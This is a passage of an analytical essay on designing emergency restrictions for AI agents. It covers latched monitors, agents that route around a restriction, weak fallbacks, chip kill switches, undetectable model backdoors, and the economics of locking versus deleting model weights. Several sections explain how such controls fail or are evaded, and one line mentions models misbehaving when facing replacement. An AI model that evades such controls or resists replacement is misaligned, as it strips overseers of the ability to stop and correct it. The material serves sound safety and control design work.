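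In the software task, a is selecting an unreviewed version and b is routing customers to it. The danger lies in the order of these actions, but a flat list can only restrict actions individually. An operator who has only flat lists can forbid b entirely, which is often acceptable for a few hours in an emergency but blocks legitimate work while it is in force.

The alternative is a checker that records the agent's actions and must keep that record when the mode changes. If the monitor moves the agent to a tighter mode and restarts with an empty record, an agent that did action a before the alarm could then do action b, even though the looser mode would have blocked b after a. The checker would treat b as the agent's first action.

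Zhu and Wang built a checker with such a memory. A person approves a structured description of the task, including the allowed sequences of actions, and the checker compares every action and every change of plan with that description. If the policy or a relevant fact changes, the checker suspends the work until it has approved the remaining plan again, much as a latched restriction stays in place until it is reset.

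The tests covered 96 cases, half of which drifted outside the approved task. The checker prevented every forbidden outcome in those 48 cases and let the other 48 finish. A simpler checker that knew the full order of actions stopped every forbidden sequence but let through 11 cases with other problems, such as an out-of-date approval. A checker therefore needs to remember earlier actions, but that memory alone is not enough. The tests used small tasks with a fixed set of possible actions, and the guarantee depends on someone writing the right rules. The checker cannot work out from an ordinary written request which sequences the person would have wanted to forbid.

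### Other paths to the same effect

A restriction may keep working as designed while a group of agents reaches the forbidden result another way. Han and Boyle give the example of a delivery company where planning agents produce routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents maintain the communication links. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it while deliveries elsewhere continue.

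The agents then learn to work faster. Checkers save verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore failed links. When the supervisor next closes a region, the planners produce no new routes for it, but a checker sends a saved route to a dispatcher over a repaired link, and the vehicles still go. No agent has exceeded its permissions or tried to defy the supervisor. The restriction could stop deliveries only if every delivery needed a new route, which was true when the company designed it.

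The change would not show up in normal operation, because deliveries outside an emergency remain timely and compliant. The company would discover it only by closing a region, which it might not do until a real emergency. Its documented "region closed" mode has become a hidden mode in which deliveries continue.

Han and Boyle call a system reversible as long as at least one feasible intervention remains. An intervention is feasible if it keeps the probability of the forbidden effect at or below a limit ε and useful service at or above a level u. Suppose the company sets ε at 1% and u at 90% of deliveries to other regions. Withholding routes might at first leave a 0.5% risk and preserve 95% of service. If learning then raises the risk to 60%, the supervisor can still order routes withheld, but that intervention is no longer feasible. Shutting everything down would meet the risk limit but not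 the service minimum.

In the example, the solution is a gate at the point where vehicles leave, which accepts a dispatch only with a current authorization for the region. An old route then can't be used without a new approval. The company must test the gate before the old restriction stops working, and transfer any closure already in force. The gate is easy to add, but it is harder to notice the problem in time. Han and Boyle also concede that new forms of cooperation could create a way around any single gate.

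Han and Boyle also distinguish an intervention that works from one that the supervisor has good reason to trust. If the records omit that a dispatcher delegated its authority to another agent, the gate may still work, but nobody can confirm this from them. A repair agent that finds a link down also cannot tell whether it broke or the supervisor cut it, so a separate process has to approve repairs. The paper presents all this as a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its example proves that a restriction can fail in this way but doesn't show how often real groups of agents would learn such detours.

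### A fallback with weaker safeguards

The subset argument compares a restricted agent with its former self and leaves out the fallback that takes over its work.

Restricting the accounts agent can increase the total permissions in use if it activates a fallback that was idle before. The rule guarantees that the agent's permissions after the restriction are a subset of its normal ones, but it doesn't limit the fallback's permissions. Suppose the company stops the agent and restarts its old payment script, which can pay any account without the agent's €1,000 limit or list of approved suppliers. The agent now has no permissions, but the company's software as a whole has more than before the restriction.

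The company can prevent this by requiring A′ ∪ F ⊆ A, so that the fallback is allowed to do only what the agent could already do in normal mode. But a fallback with the same permissions can still be easier to deceive. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. If a company replaced an agent protected by Progent with an older, unprotected one and these rates applied, about 200 of 500 attacks would succeed instead of five.

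People are not always a safer fallback. A clerk who normally approves ten payments a day may have to process two hundred during an emergency, with suppliers on the phone, and will probably check each one less carefully. Attackers may also trigger a false alarm if they know the fallback is weaker. The operator should test the fallback against the same attacks as the main system, at the workload it would face in an emergency.

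### The emergency channel as a way in

A control that can stop a system from outside needs a channel for its commands, and an attacker may use that channel too. This risk is central to a dispute about AI chips. In 2025 some American commentators and policymakers proposed kill switches that could disable the chips remotely. Around the same time, a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA, a leading maker of AI chips, over alleged security risks in its products. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in an August blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

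NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. Good security uses several layers so that no single failure disables a system, but a kill switch creates a single point of failure. NVIDIA's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a hostile command could endanger people who have nothing to do with AI misuse. The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found flaws in it that outsiders could have exploited. NVIDIA also rejects the comparison with remotely erasing a phone, because the phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on. It likens a chip kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

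Supporters of chip controls have given two different replies. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by an advocacy group that backs the bill of that name, agrees that chips should not have kill switches. The bill would require companies to verify where exported chips are, and it explicitly does not require a kill switch. One verification method estimates a chip's location to within about 50 miles by timing a signal, and it cannot slow or stop the chip. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) also reported that the bill would not mandate kill switches. This reply defends the bill well but does not answer NVIDIA's objection to kill switches, because a location check cannot restrict anything.

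NVIDIA has since moved closer to the bill's supporters on location tracking. It introduced optional location software and, as Wccftech reported, said that its chips have no feature for disabling them remotely. By early December 2026 it had announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congressional leaders had also agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

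In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues for chips that work only while they keep receiving signed licenses. He lists three ways to attack the system that issues the licenses. Someone who stole the signing keys could keep unauthorized chips running. Someone who destroyed every key would permanently disable the chips, making a reversible restriction irreversible. Cutting communications would stop the chips once their current licenses ran out. Petrie proposes secure backups of the keys, licenses that last for days, and requiring several independent parties to sign together.

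That last rule answers part of NVIDIA's objection, but requiring more of the key holders to sign makes theft harder and sabotage easier. Suppose five parties each hold one key, without backups, and any three can issue a license. A thief must steal three keys, and a saboteur must destroy three, because the remaining two cannot issue a license. If all five had to sign, the thief would need five keys but the saboteur would have to destroy only one. In general, if k of n parties must sign, a thief must steal k keys and a saboteur must destroy n − k + 1. Backups make sabotage harder but give thieves more copies to steal.

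The hardware involves a similar choice. Petrie would spread thousands of small locks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this leaves every lock physically exposed. A rival design puts one controlling processor inside a protective enclosure, which is easier to defend but creates the single point of failure that worries NVIDIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes this design, concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also acknowledges that chip controls will work only if their components can withstand attack.

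Both sides therefore agree that an insecure switch would be dangerous, but disagree about whether engineers can make one secure enough to be worth having. Neither side can settle this yet, because both are arguing about designs on paper. Ansari classes these chip mechanisms as still needing research and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. NVIDIA's argument is strongest against a secret switch controlled by one party. It is weaker against a documented switch that needs several signatures, which its post doesn't discuss, although even that switch would give a saboteur something new to attack.

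The same problem arises with the accounts agent, since every one-way control assumes that only authorized parties can send its commands. An attacker who captured the monitor could stop payments to suppliers but could not send money, because the monitor can only remove permissions. The reset channel is a more valuable target, because anyone who took over the finance director's account could restore every permission up to the ceiling C in the middle of an emergency. The company should therefore keep the two channels separate and protect the reset channel more heavily.

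### Behavior trained into the model

A model can contain behavior that no permission list shows. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can, under certain assumptions, hide such behavior from any practical test. In their example, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve the loan" and "refuse it". The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer by slightly altering any input, while the model appears normal to anyone without the key.

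The paper has two main results, which rest on different assumptions. The first is that, for any classifier, a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing power. The result doesn't cover testers who can read the model's program.

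In the second result, even a tester with the complete model and its training data has no efficient way to tell whether the model contains the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, in which the trainer draws some of the weights at random. They also assumed that certain mathematical problems, including one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are too hard to solve in practice.

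Testing more inputs doesn't help find a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains one particular string of 128 random bits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit strings. A tester who tried a billion of them every second for a century would cover about one in 10²⁰.

If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a test that could certify every model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. They do not show that any model in use has a backdoor, and they do not cover the large language models that run today's agents. They also concern backdoors that a trainer plants deliberately, not behavior that a model picks up by accident.

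A backdoor does not give a model new permissions. In read-only mode, a backdoored accounts agent still can't send money as long as all its actions pass through the check. The danger is that someone with the key could misuse the permissions the agent keeps. In "no new payments" mode, for example, they could make it draft a plausible payment to the wrong account, which a busy clerk might approve. The list of permitted actions correctly includes drafting payments, but it can't show which payments the agent will draft. Switching to an earlier model from the same supplier may not help, since that model could have the same backdoor.

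### What an operator can check

Permission lists are the easiest part to check. A program can verify that each mode's permissions are a subset of the previous mode's. People can then ask what each removed permission was for and which other programs relied on it, and they should do the same for the fallback.

Engineers can also inspect the code that enforces the lists and the channels that carry emergency commands. After imposing a restriction, they can attempt the forbidden action in a test environment, as Sendmail 8.10.2 did when it tried to regain root. For groups of agents, Han and Boyle propose keeping a written record of the effect each restriction should block, the evidence that the restriction works, and the events that call for a new test, such as a new communication link or a new delegation of authority.

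The update path needs its own check, because a valid restriction can become useless after someone changes the system around it. The company should know who can alter the permission lists, the checker, the monitor and the model, and should require a signature for each change. Replacing the model needs particular care because, even if every list stays the same, the new model may use its permissions quite differently, so earlier tests of behavior no longer apply.

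Nobody can currently check everything a model would do. Suppose the company gives the accounts agent 3,000 randomly chosen test cases and finds no harmful action. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 0.1%. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could still do something harmful about once a day. This limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, and an attacker with a secret trigger would choose a case unlike them.

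For this reason, limits outside the model matter even when the model has passed its tests. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The centre recommended giving agents only the access a task requires and being able to halt them immediately, if necessary by cutting their connections to the network and the model.

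## When a permanent restriction is worth its cost

An operator who receives an alarm about a model usually has to act before knowing whether the alarm is true, because no test can rule out harmful behavior. The operator could lock the model away and decide later whether to bring it back, or delete every copy of the weights and give up that choice. Economists have studied similar decisions about forests, floods and inflation since the 1970s. Their work offers reasons both to keep the choice open and to give it up.

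### The value of deciding later

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner unsure of the forests' future value might replace each uncertain benefit with its average and choose the plan with the highest total. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion.

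The averages leave out what the planner can do with later information. A planner who keeps the forest can find out what it is worth and still build the road, while one who has cut it down may learn the same facts too late to act on them. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example in which a government can keep a forest or convert it to farmland. If the government waits to find out the forest's value, it can pick the better option. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, keeping it yields 320 and converting it yields 140. If not, keeping it yields only 60 and converting it still yields 140.

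Quasi-option value is the value of the information that someone gains by delaying an irreversible choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in two periods. Let θ be the unknown fact, K(θ) the later benefit of keeping the asset, D(θ) the later benefit of destroying it, and E the average over everything θ might be. Then:

quasi-option value = E[max{K(θ), D(θ)}] − max{E[K(θ)], E[D(θ)]}

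The first term is the average result of learning θ and then choosing. The second is the result of choosing the option that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows θ can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

Suppose an alarm about an AI model has a 10% chance of being true. Restoring a dangerous model would cause €1,000 million of harm, and deleting a harmless one would destroy €20 million of value. If the developer had to choose now, it would delete the model, because the expected loss is €18 million from deleting it and €100 million from restoring it. If an investigation will reveal the truth, the developer can instead lock the model away, then restore it if it is harmless or delete it if it is dangerous. Ignoring the cost of waiting, this reduces the expected loss to zero, so the quasi-option value is €18 million.

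That value disappears if investigating can't reveal anything new. If the developer suspects a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, months of testing may leave the probability at 10%, and the developer would make the same choice as on the first day. The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay helps only if further information can reduce ignorance.

The argument also favors imposing the reversible restriction immediately, because the harm may happen before the investigation ends if the developer leaves the model running. In a similar problem from climate policy, *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) weighs two irreversible mistakes: environmental damage from doing too little and wasted investment from doing too much. Unlike a government facing climate change, a developer can often pause the model during the investigation,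 and it avoids both mistakes as long as the lock holds.

The original theorem covers all-or-nothing choices, such as deletion. It is less certain to hold for choices of degree, such as how much of a model's knowledge of chemistry to remove. Some economists concluded that the result often fails for such choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds more widely, and that the two real exceptions they discuss are probably unimportant in practice.

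Keeping a model's weights is cheap. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a "small and low-cost first step". Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Both documents concern ordinary retirements, but a developer could store a model withdrawn in an emergency just as cheaply.

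Storing a model instead of deleting it costs money and leaves the risk that someone will later wrongly return it to use. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning after preserving something from the net value of preserving it. A developer deciding whether to delete a model needs the net value, which accounts for both the storage bill and this risk.

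### The case for giving up the choice

The classic argument for commitment comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. Once houses are there, however, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build the houses, so the government has to pay for flood defenses. A law against building there would have avoided the expense.

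The officials in this example choose the best option available at each point, yet the result is worse than if they had followed a fixed rule. This happens because people's early decisions depend on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government acts, those decisions have already been made, so it treats them as fixed and ignores how expectations of its own policy shaped them. Kydland and Prescott stress that the case for rules does not depend on officials being "stupid or evil".

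An AI developer could face the same problem. Suppose it announces that any model that breaks out of a test environment will stay locked for a year. Its customers expect it to lift the lock sooner, so they run payroll and delivery schedules on the model without a fallback. If the model then breaks out, keeping it locked for a year would hurt so many customers that lifting the lock early may be the best choice left. If the customers had believed the announcement, they would have kept fallbacks, and the lock would have hurt them much less.

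Another, simpler argument for permanence is that someone may lift a reversible restriction when they shouldn't. This could be a manager who is losing customers, an investigator who misses the fault, or an attacker with access to the reset. Deleting the weights protects against all three if no copy survives.

These risks can grow with time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a country's aims can change when new people take office, so its present intentions only partly reassure rivals. Similarly, a company director who imposed a restriction may leave, and a successor who never saw the incident may be more willing to lift it. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that pressure to work faster and more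 cheaply tends to weaken approval procedures. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how quickly this happens.

### A rule for choosing

A simple model brings the two arguments together. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, and q the probability that someone wrongly lifts a reversible restriction on a truly dangerous system. Let H be the harm if that happens, and V the value that a permanent restriction destroys after a false alarm. The expected losses are:

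| Restriction | If the system is dangerous (probability p) | If the alarm is false (probability 1 − p) | Overall expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | q·H | 0 | p·q·H |
| Permanent | 0 | V | (1 − p)·V |

Permanence is therefore better only if

p·q·H > (1 − p)·V

In the developer's case, p = 0.1, H = 1,000 and V = 20, so the right-hand side is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If q = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5, and the developer should keep the restriction reversible. If q = 0.3, the left-hand side is 30, and deletion is better. The two options are equal at q = 0.18. These numbers are illustrative, but the better option for the same alarm and model can depend entirely on how reliable the reset is.

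The right-hand side is also the quasi-option value from the earlier example, which is what the developer would gain from keeping the model if nobody ever lifted a restriction wrongly. The left-hand side is what the developer loses because people sometimes lift restrictions wrongly.

For some systems, a permanent restriction is never worthwhile. Even if someone were certain to lift a reversible restriction wrongly, the expected harm would be p × H = 100. Deleting a model worth more than about €111 million would have a higher expected cost.

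A developer also doesn't have to make the final choice on the day of the alarm. Suppose it locks the model away, and the investigation raises the probability of danger from 10% to 90%. The expected loss from deletion falls from 18 to 2, while the expected harm from keeping the model rises to 45 even with the more reliable reset, so deletion is clearly better. If the investigation instead lowers the probability to 1%, the expected loss from deletion is 19.8, while the expected harm from keeping the model is 0.5 with the more reliable reset and 3 with the less reliable one. Immediate deletion therefore makes sense mainly if the lock might fail before the investigation ends, or if the investigation is unlikely to find anything out.

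Considering only one reset request at a time can lead a company to underestimate q. Shu and Wei use a standard formula to show how small risks add up over many actions, and it also applies to requests. If each request to restore a dangerous model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly succeeding, the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 19% after four requests, which is just enough to make deletion the better choice in this example, and about 30% after seven. A company can slow this growth by hearing further requests only if they include new evidence.

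### Making a reset harder without making it impossible

Before deleting anything, the developer could try to lower q, for example by requiring several people to approve a reset. If each of k approvers independently has a 30% chance of wrongly approving the return of a dangerous model, the chance that they all do is 0.3ᵏ.

More approvals also take more time, which is costly if the alarm was false. Suppose each approval takes five days, one after another, and every day without a harmless model costs €0.5 million. The expected losses, in millions of euros, are then:

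| Approvals needed | q | Expected harm | Expected cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 30 | 2.25 | 32.25 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 2.7 | 6.75 | 9.45 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.81 | 9 | 9.81 |

Deletion has an expected cost of 18, which makes it better than the reversible restriction only when there is one approver. A third approver is still worth the delay, but a fourth is not, because waiting for another signature does more harm than the small amount it prevents.

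The calculation depends on the approvers being independent. If they all read the same investigation report, an error in it may mislead them all. If the report wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time and everyone trusts it, q can't fall below 0.1 however many people sign. With four approvers, the total expected loss would then be at least 19, which is worse than deletion. Having one approver check the report and another run separate tests would be better than collecting more signatures on the same evidence.

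Delay can also be useful in itself. Kydland and Prescott, whom economists often cite in favor of binding rules, suggested making rules difficult and slow to change rather than permanent. For example, new monetary and tax rules would take effect two years after Congress passed them, except in emergencies. The equivalent for AI systems would let an operator tighten a restriction immediately but lift it only after a waiting period.

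Patell and Guest similarly consider locking assets for a set time instead of destroying them. Suppose the developer locks the model for 20 days with no way to open it sooner, and this lowers q from 0.3 to 0.05 because the investigation can finish and customers can arrange substitutes. The expected harm is then 5 and the expected cost of the delay is 9, for a total of 14, which is less than the total for deletion. A 30-day lock with the same effect on q would bring the total to 18.5, slightly more than for deletion.

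A reset could also be temporary. Patell and Guest describe the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Similarly, a developer could restore a model for two weeks at a time, and the restriction would return unless the approvers renewed the permission. This would limit harm that builds up gradually but do little against harm that happens within minutes.

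### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that no copy of the weights survives elsewhere. Suppose q = 0.3 and there is a 50% chance that an outsider with a copy will cause the same harm anyway. Deletion then prevents an expected harm of 15 instead of 30, which no longer justifies its expected cost of 18. The developer may also train a similar model later and recreate the danger.

Reversibility is a matter of degree as well. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. If a model is locked for a month, its users never get that month of use back. V should therefore cover only the losses that deletion adds to those of a temporary lock, such as the cost of retraining and any abilities that retraining fails to reproduce. The rule leaves out the harm that either restriction may cause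 if the fallback is poor.

The rule also treats V as fixed, which leaves out Kydland and Prescott's point about expectations. If customers know that a restriction may be permanent, they have more reason to keep a fallback, which lowers V. But they may also avoid the model, or conceal problems that could lead the developer to delete it. Concealment would leave the developer with fewer true alarms, and the rule has no term for that loss.

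Permanence may also affect how models respond to being shut down. Anthropic cites misbehavior by models facing replacement as one reason for preserving their weights.

Attackers can affect p, because a competitor or hostile government has a reason to fake an alarm that automatically deletes a model. If fake alarms lowered the share of true alarms from 10% to 2%, the expected harm from a reversible restriction would be 6 even with q = 0.3, while the expected cost of deletion would be 19.6. Patell and Guest discuss an automatic mechanism that would lock or destroy important assets if their owner attacked another country. They warn that a false alarm could be disastrous if nothing could halt the mechanism. If it could be halted, a powerful owner might escape the penalty.

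The most serious disagreement is likely to be about H. If the worst outcome would cost €1 trillion instead of €1 billion, permanence becomes better as soon as q exceeds 0.018%. No company could show from experience that its reset was that reliable. Someone who considers such a catastrophe possible will therefore favor deletion in almost every case, while someone who doesn't will see it as destroying a useful model for no good reason. The rule can't settle this disagreement, because H is one of its inputs. It also requires a probability for each outcome, and people may have little basis for estimating one for rare catastrophes, as the OECD chapter acknowledges in discussing climate change.

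When the values are this uncertain, a more elaborate formula may not help much. A study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, cited in the OECD chapter, found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. For an AI developer, estimating H and q well is likely to matter more than refining the rule.

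### Locking in a bad rule

Deleting one model leaves the developer free to build different ones, but a permanent rule about how all later models must behave would be much harder to correct. Patell and Guest consider such a rule as a way for a country to guarantee that its AI systems will never help it attack others. Because AI systems help to develop their successors, each system would have to refuse to help build a new one unless the new one was bound by the same rule. If this worked, the rule would pass from one generation to the next indefinitely.

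Patell and Guest warn that the same technology could lock in poorly chosen or malicious principles. Suppose that after an attack on a power grid, a government permanently prevents all AI systems from looking for flaws in software. The rule would stop some attackers, but it would also stop defenders from using AI to find and repair the same flaws. If the government later saw its mistake, it could not reverse the rule. A government with bad intentions could use the same method to make every later system obey the ruling party.

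A lock of this kind would also deliberately suppress the ability to change an AI system's goals, an ability many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. Developers who discovered a fault in the locked behavior could no longer retrain the system to fix it.

The warning concerns a technology that doesn't yet exist. Patell and Guest say developers can't yet reliably steer the behavior of even one model, and that steering many generations would presumably be harder. But the concern also applies to simpler tools, including proposed chips on which one rule could bind later rules.

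In the decision rule, a lock on all later systems raises H because it may prevent harm from many future models, but it also raises V because the loss extends to all of them if the lock is a mistake. The probability of error matters more too, because the people who write it have to judge systems that nobody has built yet, while an operator can judge a specific model on evidence from its own logs and tests. The case for permanence is therefore stronger for the weights of one model that an investigation has found dangerous than for a general rule written during an emergency. A general rule could instead expire on a set date unless legislators renewed it, so they would have to reconsider it once they knew more.

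## What machines, reactors, phones and vehicles show

How difficult a reset should be depends on how often people make mistakes with resets, and AI developers have little experience to judge that by. Engineers who build presses, reactors and aircraft have much more. They have long needed restrictions that anyone can impose in a second and nobody lifts by accident, and they have written their solutions into standards. A standard records what experienced people agreed to require, but it seldom includes figures on how many injuries each clause prevents. Standards are therefore better evidence of which problems arise than of how well each solution works.

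### Machines: resetting without restarting

The most familiar latched restriction is the red emergency-stop button on a factory machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode. The stop must stay in force until someone resets it by hand, and until then no start command may affect the stopped operations. ISO (2006) added the requirements for manual reset and mechanical latching when it replaced the 1996 edition.

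Resetting an emergency stop button must not start the machine. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that the reset only makes a restart possible, and someone must then press a separate start control. The person at the button may be unable to see a colleague who is still reaching into the machine, and the second step gives that person time to check.

The same rule would help with the accounts agent. Suppose 200 payments pile up while the agent is blocked. If the reset restores its permission to send payments and the agent immediately sends all 200, the finance director has both restored the permission and released the payments with one click. Under the machine rule, the reset would restore the permission but leave the queue frozen until someone checked it and released it with a second command.

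ISO also requires a machine's instructions to tell users to inspect the machine and find out why the button was pressed before they release it, according to *Intended resetting* by IDEC, which makes such switches. A related standard for safety controls, which PLCnext summarizes for programmers, requires a separate, manually operated reset device and working protective equipment. The reset takes effect when the operator lets go of the control, so a jammed or taped-down button cannot keep resetting the machine. A configuration file that permanently authorizes resets is the software equivalent of a taped-down button, so each reset of an AI agent should require a new command.

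The machine rules place few limits on who may reset an emergency stop. ISO advises against buttons that need a key to release, because someone who hits the button in an emergency could injure a hand on a key left in it. IDEC notes that the standard does not require any protection against unintended resets, and suggests padlocks instead. Each worker who enters the danger zone hangs a padlock on the pressed button and keeps the key, so the machine cannot run until the last worker has come out.

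Padlocks let the people in danger veto a restart, whereas the approval schemes in the previous section gave that veto to the people in charge. A company could similarly let an investigator who is still copying logs place one hold on the accounts agent and let the bank place another. However, one absent keyholder can keep the system down.

An emergency stop must also leave other protections working. ISO gives the examples of fire suppression and the release of trapped people, and notes that brakes and magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism, may need to keep running. The accounts agent's permission to cancel payments is a similar protection. ISO makes the designer responsible for working this out, so the person pressing the button should not have to consider what the stop will do. By that measure, the accounts agent's read-only mode is badly designed, because the person choosing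 it has to remember that it blocks cancellations.

Guidance published by NIST, the US standards agency, requires a machine's emergency stop to also halt upstream and downstream equipment if leaving that equipment running could be dangerous. An emergency stop for an AI agent likewise needs to halt any helpers the agent has already started if leaving them running could be dangerous.

Some stops do not need a latch. The mobile robot described in the manual chapter *Operational Safety* stops for an obstacle and resumes its route by itself once the obstacle has moved. But after someone presses its emergency-stop button, a person must resolve the problem and restart the robot by hand. This distinction is sensible because the robot's sensors can confirm that an obstacle has gone, but a person may press the button for a reason that no sensor can detect.

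Manual reset has drawbacks too. Kenexis, a consultancy for process plants, describes an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and discusses cases where automatic reset is less hazardous. Designers of a reset for an AI system should check that it would work during the emergency. If the finance director logs in through a service that the restriction has taken offline, the company cannot lift the restriction even when everyone agrees it should.

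In software, the latch may be a setting. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes an emergency-stop component that the programmer can set to allow or prevent automatic restart once the button is released. A mechanical latch is visible on the button, but someone has to read the configuration to learn whether a software latch is enabled.

### Reactors: finishing a protective action

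IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear reactor safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, and an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells the agency's reviewers to look in the plant's logic diagrams for "seal-in" features, which hold a command in place after the signal that caused it has disappeared. A seal-in may include a time delay, and it need not engage until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, so a momentary false signal need not start the whole sequence.

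The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* requires manually started actions to run to completion as well, and to depend on as little equipment as possible.

Suppose the accounts agent's emergency procedure blocks new payments, cancels those due tonight and then warns the bank. If the alarm clears after the block, a procedure without a seal-in might abandon the other two steps, and the suspicious payment would go out at midnight. With a seal-in, the procedure would finish all three steps even though the alarm had cleared. This is safe only if the designers have checked that finishing the sequence does less harm than stopping partway.

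When engineers voted on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603, some asked whether its requirement for deliberate operator action prevented a machine from ending a protective action. The standard's committee clarified that a machine may do so, because ending an action is part of controlling it, and that returning the system to normal is a separate matter. The accounts agent's monitor could therefore stop sending warnings once the bank had acknowledged one, while the block on payments stayed in force.

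Reactor operators must sometimes switch off a protection. During startup, for example, pressure is normally low, so a safeguard that reacts to low pressure would get in the way. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a modern reactor design, lets operators manually block several such safeguards while pressure is below a set value. The system removes the block automatically once pressure rises above that value, and NRC guidance gives the operator "no role" in the removal. Where a plant uses several alarm thresholds, automatic equipment must also ensure that the stricter one applies when needed.

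With these bypasses, a person decides to loosen the protection and a machine restores it. An AI developer could copy this arrangement directly. If an engineer silenced a monitor to run a test, the silence would end when the test did, even if the engineer forgot about it.

One protective device can also stop another from working. Emergency pumps and generators have devices that switch them off to prevent damage. The NRC examined the risk that such a device might shut down equipment the reactor needed. Some of these devices must be reset before the equipment can restart, so a device that protects a pump can prolong a much worse emergency. Designers may bypass the less essential ones during an emergency, but only if an alarm still sounds in the control room and operators have time to respond. In the accounts department, a limit on bank requests per minute could likewise prolong a fraud by halting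 the program that is canceling the fraudulent payments.

The NRC is revising its guidance to cover a newer edition of IEEE 603. The draft, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), contains a definition that would rule out many AI monitors. It requires a safety system to be "predictable and repeatable", which includes always producing the same output from a given set of inputs. A program that counts payments meets this condition, but a language model that judges whether payments look suspicious often doesn't, because most such models choose their words partly at random.

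The draft also allows safety systems to use hardware that passes data in only one direction to keep intruders out. A monitor behind such a device could send reports out without accepting outside commands. Someone would then have to go to the machine to reset the monitor, which would be slower but would make a reset harder for an attacker in another country.

### Software controllers that hand control back

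Engineers have developed a precise theory of when a restricted program may safely resume. It began with the Simplex architecture, originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while they ran. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a complex controller handles most of the control, a simple controller can keep the system out of danger, and a monitor switches between them.

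The monitor has to act early enough for the simple controller to succeed. For example, a rover whose simple controller only brakes needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v at maximum deceleration a. The recoverable region is the set of states in which the rover still has that distance plus a margin. The monitor switches to the simple controller whenever the complex controller's next action would take the rover out of that region.

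In the original design, the takeover was latched, meaning that the complex controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). The paper's own version returns control automatically once the takeover condition is no longer met and is unlikely to be met again soon. The second requirement is there to prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth.

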